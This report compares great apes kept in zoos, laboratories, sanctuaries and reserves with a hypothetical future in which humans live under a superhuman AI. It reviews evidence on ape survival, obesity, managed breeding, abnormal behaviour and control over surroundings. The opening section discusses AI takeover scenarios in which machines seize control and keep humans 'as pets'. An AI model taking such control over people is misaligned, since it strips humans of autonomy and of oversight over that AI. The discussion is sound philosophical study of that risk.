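# Preservation without autonomy: what zoos, sanctuaries and reserves for great apes suggest about human futures under superhuman AI

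## Apes kept by humans as a comparison for humans kept by AI

The great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) are humans' closest living relatives. Biologists count humans as great apes too, but this report uses the term only for the other species. Humans now control most of what happens to these apes. Keepers feed and house those in captivity, while governments and park authorities decide which forests remain for wild apes. Since at least 1970, people who work on artificial intelligence have used animals under human power as a comparison for how humans might live under superhuman AI. Superhuman AI here means a system, or a population of systems, that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, including planning and gaining power.

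The best-known version of this comparison is the gorilla problem, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally began the lineage that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas today have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines much more intelligent than they are.

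*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, and that they will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. It traces this worry to Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Transpolitica points out that humans also keep stronger animals in check with weapons, enclosures and greater numbers. This is a limited objection to the first premise, because making weapons and organising large groups also take intelligence.

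*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, raised the possibility that a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences might rank efficiency above its ethical obligations. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told Darrach that humans might never get control back from computers and would "survive at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. That forecast was wrong, but his remark about pets does not depend on it.

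Russell asks whether humans can keep their position, while Minsky supposes that they have already lost it to AIs that turn out to be indulgent. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, criticizes writers on AI risk for concentrating on making AI friendly and giving very little attention to the power that even a friendly AI would have. He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets because their owners could interfere with them at will, a power that political philosophers call domination.

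Suppose that humans survive and are competently cared for. They eat well and get treatment when they are ill, and few of them are miserable. But an AI has the final say over their lives, so when they disagree with it, its decision stands. What would humans have lost? One possible answer is nothing important. Another is that the loss would be so great and lasting that it would count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers more than extinction.

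Russell writes that if gorillas could describe their species' situation, the consensus would be very negative. Their situation varies, however. A gorilla behind glass in a city and a gorilla in a protected forest both live under human power, but their days have little in common. This variety makes apes a useful comparison, because researchers can compare actual lives under different keepers. Here, "keeper" means whoever has the final say, whether a zoo, an agency, a park authority or an AI.

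### Where apes live under human power

Captive apes are kept in laboratories, breeding and dealing businesses, circuses, media companies, private homes, rescue centres, sanctuaries and zoos, according to *The Welfare and Status of Captive Apes*, a chapter in the State of the Apes survey series. The most important settings for the comparison are zoos, laboratory colonies, sanctuaries and, outside captivity, reserves.

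A zoo keeps animals for display, breeding, education or research. In July 2025, the Born Free Foundation, a charity that campaigns for zoos to give up great apes, said that European zoos held more than 1,500 great apes, including more than 300 in 21 British establishments, according to Nation.Cymru's *Conservationists call for urgent phaseout of keeping great apes in zoos* (2025). Chester Zoo has the most great apes of any British zoo. The BBC's *Born Free urges zoo boycott over great ape welfare* lists 18 chimpanzees and 15 orangutans there.

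World figures are much less reliable. African zoos reported only 53 chimpanzees, five gorillas and one orangutan for 2020, but according to State of the Apes these figures may be too low, because reporting is voluntary and costs money. One rescue centre knew of 27 chimpanzees in public and private zoos in Ivory Coast alone. The large zoo databases do not provide a reliable total either. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence of Overweight Individuals* (Meireles, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) uses weights for more than 2,500 adult apes, but the records include both living and dead animals.

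A laboratory colony is a group of apes that an institution keeps for experiments. Apes in laboratories are harder to count than apes in zoos, partly because the current *State of the Apes* chapter concentrates on rescue centres, sanctuaries and zoos. *Status of captive apes*, from an earlier volume in the series, describes transparency about the number, location and welfare of apes as an ongoing challenge. It also reports that chimpanzees in the United States had begun to move from laboratories to sanctuaries, and that the pace caused concern because many of them were already old.

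The sanctuary count is the best of the four. A sanctuary gives lifelong care to rescued or retired animals and normally does not breed or trade them. State of the Apes reports that 27 African sanctuaries held 1,406 great apes in 2020, up from 1,209 in 2011. The 2020 total comprised 1,261 chimpanzees, 75 gorillas and 70 bonobos. Some of these apes may live in semi-wild sites where staff prepare them for release, and the tally leaves out sanctuaries in Asia and the Americas.

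A reserve is protected habitat where animals find their own food and mates within limits that humans set. Reserves have no comparable headcount, because surveyors mostly estimate wild ape populations from sleeping nests, and the edge of a population seldom follows a park's boundary. Wild apes certainly far outnumber captive ones, so it can be misleading to describe great apes as a whole as kept animals.

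Across the captive settings, *Status and welfare of great apes and gibbons* found the available numbers incomplete but relatively static, with some apes moving between kinds of facility. Some apes are literally pets. The investigator Daniel Stiles documented 593 online advertisements for great apes from 2015 onwards, according to National Geographic's *Baby apes are being stolen for pets*, and many of the animals in this trade end up in private homes or private zoos. This trade begins with the theft of infants, whereas Minsky's phrase suggests a pampered animal.

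### Welfare, choice, control and autonomy

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, including health and feelings, and it comes in degrees. *State of the Apes* follows the Five Domains Model, in which nutrition, environment, physical health and behavioural interactions all contribute to a fifth domain, the animal's mental state. Apes survive at similar rates in African sanctuaries and accredited American zoos, but *State of the Apes* warns that survival is not necessarily a sign of good welfare. Species360's *Continuous enhancement in management, care, and welfare in great apes* (2024) uses length of life as a proxy for the welfare of populations, because healthier and happier individuals tend to live longer, but accepts that this measure cannot assess an individual.

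Choice means having more than one option. An individual has control over something when what happens to that thing depends on the individual's actions. Autonomy means running one's own life. For humans, it also includes acting on reasons one endorses and governing together with others, so a human could lose parts of autonomy that no ape has.

The situation of an adult male orangutan at the Center for Great Apes in Florida shows how choice, control and welfare can vary separately. Raised tunnels connect the centre's 19 habitats, and twelve males can move among 11 of them at different times. An ape that prefers to stay indoors can do so, and at night he can sleep inside or out. He therefore has choice, and he has some control, since his own movements settle where he spends the night. If the staff close one tunnel so that another male can pass, he can still choose among several places, but he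 has no control over that route because he cannot open the tunnel. If he catches an infection, his welfare falls even if he can still reach all the same places.

If he then recovers and the staff leave all the tunnels open permanently, he will have a dozen places to go, and most of his day will depend on what he does. But he still won't be running his own life, because every tunnel leads to another enclosure, and people decided how many habitats to build and which animals to put in them.

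An ape can also have autonomy without living well. Meireles and colleagues note that wild orangutans fall back on leaves, vines and bark during long shortages of fruit. An orangutan eating bark during a shortage has more autonomy than the one in Florida, but is quite possibly worse off that year.

### Six decisions

The name of a setting reveals only so much about the life inside it. A facility's own standards largely determine what an ape experiences from day to day, as State of the Apes observes, and two zoos can differ more than a zoo and a sanctuary do. It is more informative to ask who makes six decisions:

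- Food: what there is to eat, how much of it, and when.
- Movement: which places an individual can reach, and at what times.
- Company: with whom it lives, and whether it can get away from them.
- Breeding: whether it has offspring, and with which partner.
- Medical treatment: who examines and treats it, and whether it can refuse.
- Leaving: whether it can quit the arrangement altogether and live elsewhere.

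Most of these are matters of degree. Zoo apes choose their food, but only from what the zoo provides. At the Fauna Foundation in Canada, ropes along the ceiling and a smooth floor help Sue Ellen, a chimpanzee with limited use of her legs, move through the tunnel and around her enclosure. She can move more freely, but her keepers still decide where the tunnel goes. At a gorilla sanctuary in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, staff use rewards to train gorillas to raise an arm for examination. This is better than a struggle, but a gorilla's cooperation does not show that it could refuse treatment.

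The decisions also affect one another, sometimes decades later. Guy, a gorilla at London Zoo, was taken from Cameroon as an infant and had lived alone for 25 years when a five-year-old female, Lomie, joined him in 1969. He never fathered offspring, and Born Free Foundation's *The captives* links this to poor social skills from growing up without other gorillas. Other causes are possible, and this is a single case. If this explanation is right, the earlier decision to keep Guy alone had left him unable to breed by the time the zoo gave him the chance.

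Leaving differs from the other five. A keeper can give back much of an individual's control over food, movement or company and still be its keeper, but an individual that can leave for good no longer has a keeper. Some captive apes at least have a forest to go to. Humans under an AI whose power covered the whole planet might have nowhere to go. The list also omits law, voting and the other ways humans govern together, because apes have none of these to lose.

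### Predicting what an AI would do and judging what it has done

No AI holds humans in the condition that Minsky imagined, and facts about apes cannot show that one ever will. Sparrow acknowledges that he assumes superintelligent machines for the sake of argument and that many computer scientists think the whole discussion is silly. The economist Edoardo Campanella takes the gorilla problem seriously in a Taipei Times column but also cites experts who doubt that such machines are possible. If an AI did come to hold the final say and kept humans alive, the lives of apes might help us think about the result.

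People can use the comparison for two purposes, and the evidence supports one better than the other. The weaker use is to predict that an AI would treat humans much as humans have treated apes. Humans keep apes for display, for research, for conservation and out of concern for animals that resemble them, and an AI might share none of these motives. Campanella points out that gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans by chance, while humans are building AI by design. Russell locates the danger in how AI is designed, with machines pursuing objectives that people have specified badly. Humans therefore have a chance gorillas never had to shape their possible keeper, and the history of gorillas is a poor guide to how well humans will use it.

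The other purpose of the comparison is to take being kept as given and judge what is good or bad about it for those who are kept. This assumes that the things that matter in an ape's life also matter in a human life. That is a substantial assumption, but it doesn't require an AI's motives to resemble a zookeeper's. If apes do badly without a place to retreat from their companions, that is some reason to think humans would want one too, though it is no reason to expect an AI to provide it.

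Species360 found that great apes in zoos live much longer than they did a century ago, but this does not show that life under an AI would improve with time in the same way. The report names changing public attitudes to animals as an important driver of reform, alongside campaigning organisations and new laws, so the pressure on zoos came from other humans. The apes' longer lives are not evidence about whether anyone outside an AI could put similar pressure on it, which is a matter for prediction.

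## Health and behaviour of great apes in zoos

Zoos feed their apes every day, protect them from predators and treat them when they are ill. If captivity benefits apes at all, they should live longer in zoos than in the wild.

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and free-ranging populations of more than 50 mammal species and found that the zoo animals lived longer in 84% of them. The advantage was largest in species that breed quickly and die young. Chimpanzees, which grow and breed slowly, were an exception to the pattern, as Che-Castaldo, Havercamp and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparative survival analyses among captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in America and Japan*.

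### Survival in zoos and in forests

Che-Castaldo and colleagues' data cover 730 chimpanzees in accredited North American zoos since 1975 and 660 in Japanese zoos and one sanctuary since 1980. Half of the females lived past 35.7 years and half of the males past 30.1. From the age of two, these chimpanzees survived better than those at Gombe in Tanzania, a long-studied wild population. According to *Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension*, 64% of captive chimpanzees reach the age of 15, compared with 37% of wild ones, and 20% reach 45, compared with 3%.

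These comparisons depend heavily on which wild chimpanzees one chooses and the age at which one starts counting. The table gives average ages at death that Che-Castaldo and colleagues collected from earlier studies. Each column includes only the animals that reached the age in its heading.

| Population | All live births | Reached 1 | Reached 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive, Japan, 1921–2018 | 28.3 | 34.6 | 42.4 |
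| Wild, Ngogo, Uganda | 32.8 | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| Wild, Kanyawara, Uganda | 19.4 | 22.0 | 39.2 |
| Wild, five sites combined | 12.9 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

At birth, the captive chimpanzees could expect to live about nine years longer than those in the forest at Kanyawara, but by age 15 the difference had shrunk to about three years. Deaths in infancy and childhood sharply lower life expectancy at birth but are not counted in life expectancy at 15. Most of the captive chimpanzees' advantage over those at Kanyawara therefore comes from better survival among the young.

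Captive chimpanzees have no such advantage over the wild chimpanzees at Ngogo, whose life expectancy at birth is four and a half years longer. At age 15, the two groups have nearly equal life expectancies. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2017) followed this unusually large community from 1995 to 2016, and report in *Favorable ecological circumstances promote life expectancy in chimpanzees* that its life expectancy is within the range for human hunter-gatherers. Ngogo has no large carnivores, but neither does Kanyawara, which lies in the same forest. Wood and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in life expectancy between the two communities to food, which is more plentiful and varies less at Ngogo.

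They also point out that most data on wild chimpanzees come from communities that have suffered disease outbreaks or human disturbance. When zoo chimpanzees do better than one of these communities, the difference may partly reflect the damage humans have done to the forest. But Ngogo is not a typical forest either. Life expectancy at birth in the wild is probably best treated as a range, from about 13 years to about 33, with captive chimpanzees towards the upper end.

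The captive figures have problems too. The Japanese records in the table go back to 1921 and include animals from biomedical laboratories, so modern zoos may well do better. Che-Castaldo and colleagues' newer figures are medians, the age by which half the animals have died, and a median can be well above the average when many animals die young. Comparing their 35.7 years with the 12.9 years for the five wild sites would therefore exaggerate the difference. Their figures also exclude 109 infants that died on the day they were born, and nobody knows how many such deaths observers miss in the wild. Zoo records also leave out the wild apes that died during capture or transport.

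Among captive-born females in American zoos, the typical age at death rose from 11 years before 2001 to 27 years afterwards. The earlier figure understates how long a female could expect to live. The whole population was young in that period, with an average age of 14.5, so most of the captive-born animals at risk of dying were young too.

Orangutans provide better evidence of improvement. They once survived less well in zoos than in the wild, but their survival in zoos rose over about sixty years, and the survival of those born there between 1986 and 2005 did not differ significantly from that of wild orangutans. Modern zoo care seems to have removed a disadvantage that earlier care created. Species also respond differently to captivity. *Co–Residence between Males and Their Mothers and Grandmothers* reports that captive adult female bonobos survive better than captive adult female chimpanzees,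 and that the difference among males is similar but statistically uncertain.

### Weight and the heart

Meireles and colleagues argue that zoos should now focus less on how long apes live and more on how many years they live in good health, and that preventing obesity is central to this.

Their study used weights that zoos had entered in Species360's shared database by January 2023 for 1,290 chimpanzees, 719 western gorillas, 231 Bornean orangutans, 186 Sumatran orangutans and 141 bonobos. They compared each ape's average adult weight with the average for wild adults of the same species and sex. They classed an ape as overweight if it weighed more than 1.25 times the wild average, obese above 1.5 times and very obese above 1.75 times. The percentages below include all three classes.

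| Species | Females overweight or heavier | Males overweight or heavier | Average female weight relative to wild | Average male weight relative to wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 62% | 45% | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Bonobo | 14% | 3% | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Bornean orangutan | 88% | 81% | 1.69 | 1.47 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 74% | 72% | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Western gorilla | 67% | 12% | 1.36 | 1.08 |

The results also depend on which wild population is the standard. Wild chimpanzee subspecies differ in size, and many zoo chimpanzees are of mixed or unknown descent. The share of zoo females classed as overweight or heavier is 93% when the smaller eastern subspecies is the standard and 40% when the central subspecies is. For some species there are very few wild weights, with only five for male Sumatran orangutans, and most wild weights come from animals that hunters shot for museums. Weight alone also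 doesn't distinguish fat from muscle or a larger frame, and some evidence suggests that well-fed captive apes grow bigger. Even so, a larger frame seems unlikely to explain why 40% of female Bornean orangutans weigh more than 1.75 times the wild average.

The most probable cause is food. Wild apes eat a great deal of fibre, while zoos have traditionally fed them cultivated fruit, cereals and starchy pellets, and sometimes meat, milk and cooked rice. Orangutans are especially prone to gaining weight on such a diet. They have one of the slowest metabolisms of any primate, and in the wild they put on fat during heavy fruiting seasons, which come only every two to seven years, then live off it when fruit is scarce. Food in zoos is never scarce, and Meireles and colleagues found almost no seasonal change in weight in any of the species.

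Bonobos seem to store fat less easily, but they can still become very heavy. Kanzi, a male in a research institution, received sugary drinks and sweets for decades and reached 91 kilograms, about twice the average for a male bonobo in a zoo. Meireles and colleagues suspect that he was in their original data and that they removed him as an outlier.

Zoos have known about excess weight in great apes for decades, but only gorillas show a fairly clear decline in the share of heavy animals. Gorillas often vomit up food and eat it again, and the decline may be due more to many zoos cutting down on fruit to discourage this than to efforts to control weight. Rationing rich food does not work well in a group, because dominant animals take more than their share and leave too little for subordinates. Meireles and colleagues recommend plenty of high-fibre food that no ape is tempted to overeat, with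 only one kind of vegetable at each feeding so that the apes have less to fight over.

The apes will probably resist the change because, like humans, they prefer cultivated fruit to vegetables. An ape that always gets its favourite food may be content from day to day and still end up in poor health. A keeper who judged the apes' care only by how eagerly they ate would miss this.

Heart disease is the main cause of death among great apes in zoos, but in chimpanzees it usually differs from the common human form. In humans, fatty deposits typically narrow one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. A clot then blocks the artery, and the muscle beyond the blockage dies. Captive chimpanzees typically develop fibrosis, in which tough connective tissue builds up between the heart muscle cells, often while the coronary arteries remain fairly clear. This tissue makes the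 heart stiffer and less able to pump, and it can disturb the electrical signals that keep the heart's rhythm, so a chimpanzee that seemed healthy may die suddenly.

The cause of this fibrosis is still uncertain. Obesity and rich diets contribute to coronary disease in humans, but this does not show that they scar chimpanzees' hearts. Meireles and colleagues had no medical histories for their apes and could not test whether the heavier ones had worse hearts. Keeping apes lean has other benefits, such as easier movement, and Meireles and colleagues cite evidence that overweight female orangutans die younger. But a better diet may help chimpanzees' hearts less than the human evidence suggests.

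### Managed breeding

Zoos can no longer buy apes from the wild to replace those that die. International trade in apes is illegal, although zoos may move them between institutions for breeding, so the zoo population has to sustain itself (Strong et al., 2016).

Zoos manage breeding across many institutions. A studbook records each animal's parents, birth, moves and death. Coordinators use it to work out which animals are closely related and which family lines have few living descendants, and then recommend pairs. If the two animals live in different zoos, one has to move. Zoos can give the other animals contraception, so males and females can live together without producing more young than the zoos have room for.

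These decisions depend on what people know at the time. Zoologists once classified Bornean and Sumatran orangutans as a single species, and hybrids of the two still live in zoos.

Zoos widely use oral contraceptives for apes, according to Meireles and colleagues. They found no evidence that the pill makes apes gain weight, although some contraceptive implants do so in zoo animals. But a female that does not breed uses no energy producing milk and loses a major reason to be active, which may help explain why females are more often overweight than males. Contraception may also protect females, because Cocks (2007), in *Factors influencing the well-being and longevity of captive female orangutans*, identified giving birth as a time of high risk. It also leaves the group with fewer infants and can end a female's breeding life early. *Human uniqueness?* names contraception at Taronga Zoo in Sydney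 as one reason managed chimpanzees have their last births earlier than wild ones.

Transferring an ape changes both the group it leaves and the group it joins. In February 2016, two adult females, Erika and Moni, joined the chimpanzee colony at Royal Burgers' Zoo in Arnhem under the European breeding programme, and had to establish themselves in a group that people had chosen for them. Goldsborough, Sterck and colleagues (2022) observed the colony from November 2017 to June 2018 for *Individual variation in chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) repertoires of abnormal behaviour*. By then Erika had a middle rank and Moni a low one. Neither had a mother or offspring in the colony, while eight of the thirteen other adults did. These observations can't show whether the move caused Moni's low rank, since a resident female without such relatives also ranked low.

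Wild chimpanzees split into smaller parties and come together again, so an individual can often avoid a rival for a while. Some American zoos now try to imitate this, and have also formed larger groups with several males. The evidence that Che-Castaldo and colleagues review mostly counts against an earlier suspicion that males would be calmer with fewer rivals. In one study of accredited American zoos, groups with several males had fewer wounds than groups with one. Yet male chimpanzees in American zoos have a median life expectancy at birth of 28.4 years, compared with 34.0 in Japan, where groups tend to be smaller and less often include several males. Che-Castaldo and colleagues do not know what explains the difference in life expectancy. Diet, veterinary care or housing could be responsible, and their records do not describe the groups.

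### Two studies of abnormal behaviour

Behaviour such as repeated rocking or hair plucking is called abnormal if it is absent or rare in wild members of the species. Many people take it as a sign that an animal is suffering. Two studies of zoo chimpanzees reached quite different figures for how common it is.

Birkett and Newton-Fisher (2011), in *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?*, studied 40 chimpanzees in six accredited collections in the United States and Britain. Birkett watched each one for 30 hours and recorded everything it did, including any of 37 abnormal behaviours. Every chimpanzee showed at least two of them, and the median was five. The median share of time spent on abnormal behaviour was 4.4%, but one chimpanzee spent 62%.

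*Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees* (Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith, 2016) surveyed staff at 26 accredited American zoos about 165 chimpanzees. For each animal, staff marked which abnormal behaviours they had seen at least once in the previous two years. Staff reported some abnormal behaviour in 64% of the chimpanzees. The share fell to 48% without faeces-eating, the most common of these behaviours.

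The difference in time window should have had the opposite effect, because an animal has far more opportunity to do something once in two years than in 30 hours. Jacobson and colleagues expected their method to overestimate abnormal behaviour, if anything. But keepers have other work to do and must rely on memory, while Birkett only watched. Several behaviours on her list were also brief and easy to overlook, and the median chimpanzee among those that hit themselves did so once in 30 hours.

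The two lists also differed. Jacobson and colleagues named six kinds of abnormal behaviour and left a space for others. Birkett and Newton-Fisher listed small acts that a keeper might never think to write down, such as poking an eye or repeatedly grooming one spot, which half of their chimpanzees did.

This does not explain why the results differ for behaviours that appeared on both lists. Birkett and Newton-Fisher saw 83% of their chimpanzees eat faeces, compared with 41% in the survey. They saw 58% pluck their own hair, compared with 32% in the survey that plucked their own or another's. Keepers failing to notice the behaviour can hardly explain the whole difference in faeces-eating. In the smaller study, the median animal that ate faeces did so about once every six hours, which would give keepers hundreds of chances to see it over two years.

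The choice of groups may explain part of the difference. If chimpanzees pick up a habit from their companions, it will be common in some groups and rare in others. Forty animals from six groups then give a much less reliable estimate than forty animals from forty groups, and a few groups where the habit is common could raise the total considerably. The survey covered more zoos, so its estimate is less affected by this problem, but it depends on which zoos replied and how carefully their staff filled in the form.

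The two results, 100% and 64%, therefore conflict less than they seem to. Close enough observation would probably show most zoo chimpanzees doing something abnormal now and then. That is weak evidence about welfare, because it counts a chimpanzee that claps its hands once in 30 hours the same as one that rocks for much of the day. The time spent on abnormal behaviour is more informative, but only Birkett and Newton-Fisher measured it. Newton-Fisher had seen none of the 37 behaviours in 1,023 hours of observing wild chimpanzees in Uganda, although other researchers have occasionally recorded 17 of them in the wild.

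### Suffering, upbringing or habit

Birkett and Newton-Fisher suggest that captivity itself may cause the persistent low level of abnormal behaviour they found, and that some of it may be a sign of mental illness. Alternatively, an animal may have developed the behaviour because of bad early experiences, or learned it from others.

Upbringing matters for some behaviours. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, chimpanzees not raised by their mothers had about three times the odds of showing abnormal behaviour other than faeces-eating. Faeces-eating was instead more common in chimpanzees with a normal upbringing, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

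Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no effect of rearing, but they studied only nine hand-reared animals and combined all abnormal behaviours in their tests. If a poor upbringing makes rocking more likely and faeces-eating less likely, the two effects can cancel out when the behaviours are combined. Something like this happened in the survey, where rearing had no significant effect when Jacobson and colleagues counted all the behaviours together.

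The pattern of faeces-eating fits the idea that chimpanzees learn it from one another. Chimpanzees raised by their mothers have more chances to copy other chimpanzees than hand-raised ones do. Females had more than three times the odds of males of eating faeces, and young females also seem to learn tool use from their mothers more readily than young males do. Observers have recorded faeces-eating in at least six wild populations, where it may help chimpanzees get more nutrients from hard-to-digest seeds.

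At Arnhem, Goldsborough and colleagues found that close relatives had more similar sets of abnormal behaviours than unrelated chimpanzees did. This also fits with chimpanzees learning the behaviours from each other, although relatives share genes as well. A learned habit can still be a response to stress or boredom, so learning does not rule out poor welfare.

Goldsborough and colleagues therefore compared faeces-eating with scratching, a better-established sign of short-term stress. Chimpanzees scratch themselves more after a fight and less after another chimpanzee has consoled them. In other primates, drugs that cause anxiety increase scratching, and drugs that relieve anxiety reduce it. The link between faeces-eating and scratching seemed to vary between individuals. The result is tentative because the study covered 15 animals in one colony, but it suggests that eating faeces may be a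 response to stress in some chimpanzees and a harmless habit in others.

Some abnormal behaviours may also have outlasted their cause. An ape that began rocking when it was alone as an infant may still rock decades later in a good enclosure. The rocking is then evidence of past harm, and the present keeper may have done nothing wrong. Present conditions still have an effect. Abnormal behaviour often declines after a move to a more natural enclosure, and in one study it declined when chimpanzees ate less sugar and more fibre.

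Current suffering is therefore the hardest of the three explanations to establish from abnormal behaviour alone. Rocking or self-biting in a hand-reared ape is good reason to suspect early harm, and a sudden increase would be a reason to look for a current problem. If a chimpanzee eats faeces and its mother did the same, the behaviour is weak evidence of either early harm or current suffering.

Visitors might cause apes stress. Zoos often design enclosures so that people can see the apes easily. Lopresti-Goodman and Villatoro-Sorto (2022), in *The Benefits and Challenges of Conducting Primate Research in Different Settings*, found that researchers disagree about how visitors affect the animals. Some think that visitors provide stimulation, others find no effect, and others report more fear, aggression and abnormal behaviour, along with higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Differences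 in crowd size and noise may explain some of the disagreement.

Harm from visitors is easier to reduce than harm from early separation. Lopresti-Goodman and Villatoro-Sorto say that screens, places to retreat to and more control over the surroundings can lower aggression and abnormal behaviour. They argue in general for keeping primates in more natural settings, but a zoo can follow their advice about visitors without closing.

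Lopresti-Goodman and Villatoro-Sorto also report a study in which zoo chimpanzees were more likely to behave abnormally than chimpanzees in laboratories or sanctuaries. The zoo animals had come from many places, including laboratories, so the result does not show that zoos caused the difference. Lopresti-Goodman and Villatoro-Sorto add that an animal without abnormal behaviour may still have poor welfare.

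### A protocol for assessing chimpanzee welfare

No single sign of welfare is reliable enough, so assessors now combine several. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol* (Mc Gill, Bueno and Anderson, 2025) adapts a European system for farm animals to captive chimpanzees. The system's four principles are good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. These divide into twelve criteria, such as the absence of prolonged hunger and comfort when resting.

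Mc Gill and colleagues took 101 possible indicators of chimpanzee welfare from 164 published studies and chose 30 that had strong evidence and that zoos could realistically use. Fourteen are animal-based, meaning they record the chimpanzee's own condition or behaviour, and the other sixteen are resource-based, meaning they record what the zoo provides. Mc Gill and colleagues preferred animal-based indicators because apes can do badly even in a zoo that provides a great deal.

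To assess hunger, an assessor checks the diet record and the animal's body condition. The diet record should show food that suits a chimpanzee and takes time to find and handle. The assessor scores body condition by eye on a ten-point scale. Researchers have checked this scale against the weights and skin folds of sedated chimpanzees, so it is a better guide to fat than the weights in the overweight study. A dominant chimpanzee that takes most of the food and a subordinate that gets too little should receive different body condition scores even if their diet records are the same.

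Thirst is harder to assess. The direct test for dehydration requires taking a blood sample, which would disturb the animals. The assessor therefore counts the water points and checks that they work, that they are clean and that every member of the group can reach them. This is a reasonable substitute, but it measures what the zoo provides rather than whether the animals are dehydrated. Four of the twelve criteria have no animal-based indicator.

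Mc Gill and colleagues propose the protocol but do not claim to have shown that zoos using it have healthier or happier chimpanzees. It should still help zoos find problems that don't show up in survival figures, such as obesity in a chimpanzee that may live for decades.

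## Choice and control over one's surroundings

Two zoo chimpanzees can have the same diet, floor space and medical record but differ in how much control they have over their day. Most experiments on whether this control matters have used monkeys, rats and dogs, because researchers can easily give one animal a working lever and another a lever that does nothing. There is less evidence from apes, and it is harder to interpret.

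### A door and a button

Suppose a chimpanzee lives in an indoor room with a door to a grassy yard and a button beside the door. The yard is available to her if she can get into it at some time of day, and she uses it if she goes out. She has effective control over the door if pressing the button changes whether or when it opens. She has perceived control if she expects that pressing the button will open it. These usually occur together, but not always.

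| Situation | Yard available | Yard used | Control effective | Control perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button works, but she prefers to stay in | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A timer opens the door at ten, and she ignores the button | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A timer opens the door at ten, and she presses the button at ten every day | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Staff have mended a button that was broken for years, and she no longer tries it | Yes | No | Yes | No |

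The chimpanzee who presses the button at ten could discover her mistake only if she didn't press it one morning and saw the door open anyway. The chimpanzee whose button has been mended would have to press it to learn that it now works. Someone who recorded only how often each chimpanzee went out could easily mistake the one who has given up on the button for one who dislikes grass.

*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) defines control as the ability to produce desired results predictably, so an animal with control both causes an effect and expects it. A chimpanzee who doesn't yet know that the button for her door has been repaired lacks control by this definition, even though pressing it would open the door. The two conditions call for different remedies. A mechanic can quickly restore effective control by repairing the button, but the chimpanzee then has to learn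 that it works.

Options must also lead to different consequences to count as genuine choices, according to *Updating the Five Provisions*, a 2026 paper on welfare standards. A second button that opened the same door, for example, would not add a choice.

Control is one ingredient of agency. In *Animal agency, animal awareness and animal welfare*, Špinka (2019) describes agency as an animal's self-motivated engagement with its environment. He distinguishes four levels, each building on the one below. At the lowest level, a chimpanzee sits still or merely reacts to events such as a door banging. At the second, she goes out because there is food in the yard. At the third, she fiddles with a button to find out how it works, without any immediate benefit. At the highest, an animal pursues long-term goals in the light of its own past. Špinka thinks this level is much less prominent in nonhuman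 animals than the second and third.

He argues that agency improves welfare because animals often enjoy it and because the skills they gain help them cope later. He also suggests, more tentatively, that it enriches an animal's awareness. But more activity is not always better, since doing nothing may be best for an animal that is resting or ill.

### The yoked design

A zoo that gives its chimpanzees a yard also gives them sunlight, grass and more room, so better behavior afterward does not show that having a choice helped them.

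The yoked design avoids this problem. An experimenter exposes two animals to the same series of unpleasant events, such as bursts of noise. One animal, the master, has a lever that ends each burst. The other, the yoked animal, has no working lever, and its noise starts and stops exactly when the master's does. Both hear the same amount of noise, but only the master can stop it. A third animal goes into the same apparatus but hears no noise, which shows the effect of the apparatus alone. If the master and the yoked animal differ afterwards, the amount of noise cannot be the reason.

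Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, define control by comparing the probability of an outcome when the animal performs some act with its probability when the animal doesn't. If the two are equal for everything the animal could do, it has no control. If they differ for some act, the animal can make the outcome more likely by either acting or refraining. Suppose the chimpanzee's door opens within a minute 90% of the time when she presses the button. If it also opens 90% of the time when she doesn't, the button gives her no control. If it opens only 10% of the time when she doesn't, the button gives her a great deal of control.

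Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976), in *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, used the design with rhesus monkeys and measured their blood cortisol. Dufour (1977) reprints the full paper in *Recent Literature on the Non-Auditory Effects of Noise*. Half of the 24 monkeys were one year old and half were three. The noise was a recording of power tools, heavy machinery and drills, played at 100 decibels in four 13-minute periods with two minutes of silence between them. The experimenters had spent eleven days training the masters to press a lever. At the end of each period the experimenters presented the lever, the masters pressed it within a few seconds, and the noise stopped. The yoked monkeys heard the same amount of noise but never saw the lever.

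Afterwards, the masters' cortisol had risen no more than that of monkeys that had heard no noise, while the yoked monkeys' had risen significantly more. When Hanson and colleagues then disconnected the lever, the former masters' cortisol rose to about the yoked monkeys' level. Longer exposure to noise is unlikely to explain this, because the yoked monkeys' response did not change over the same period.

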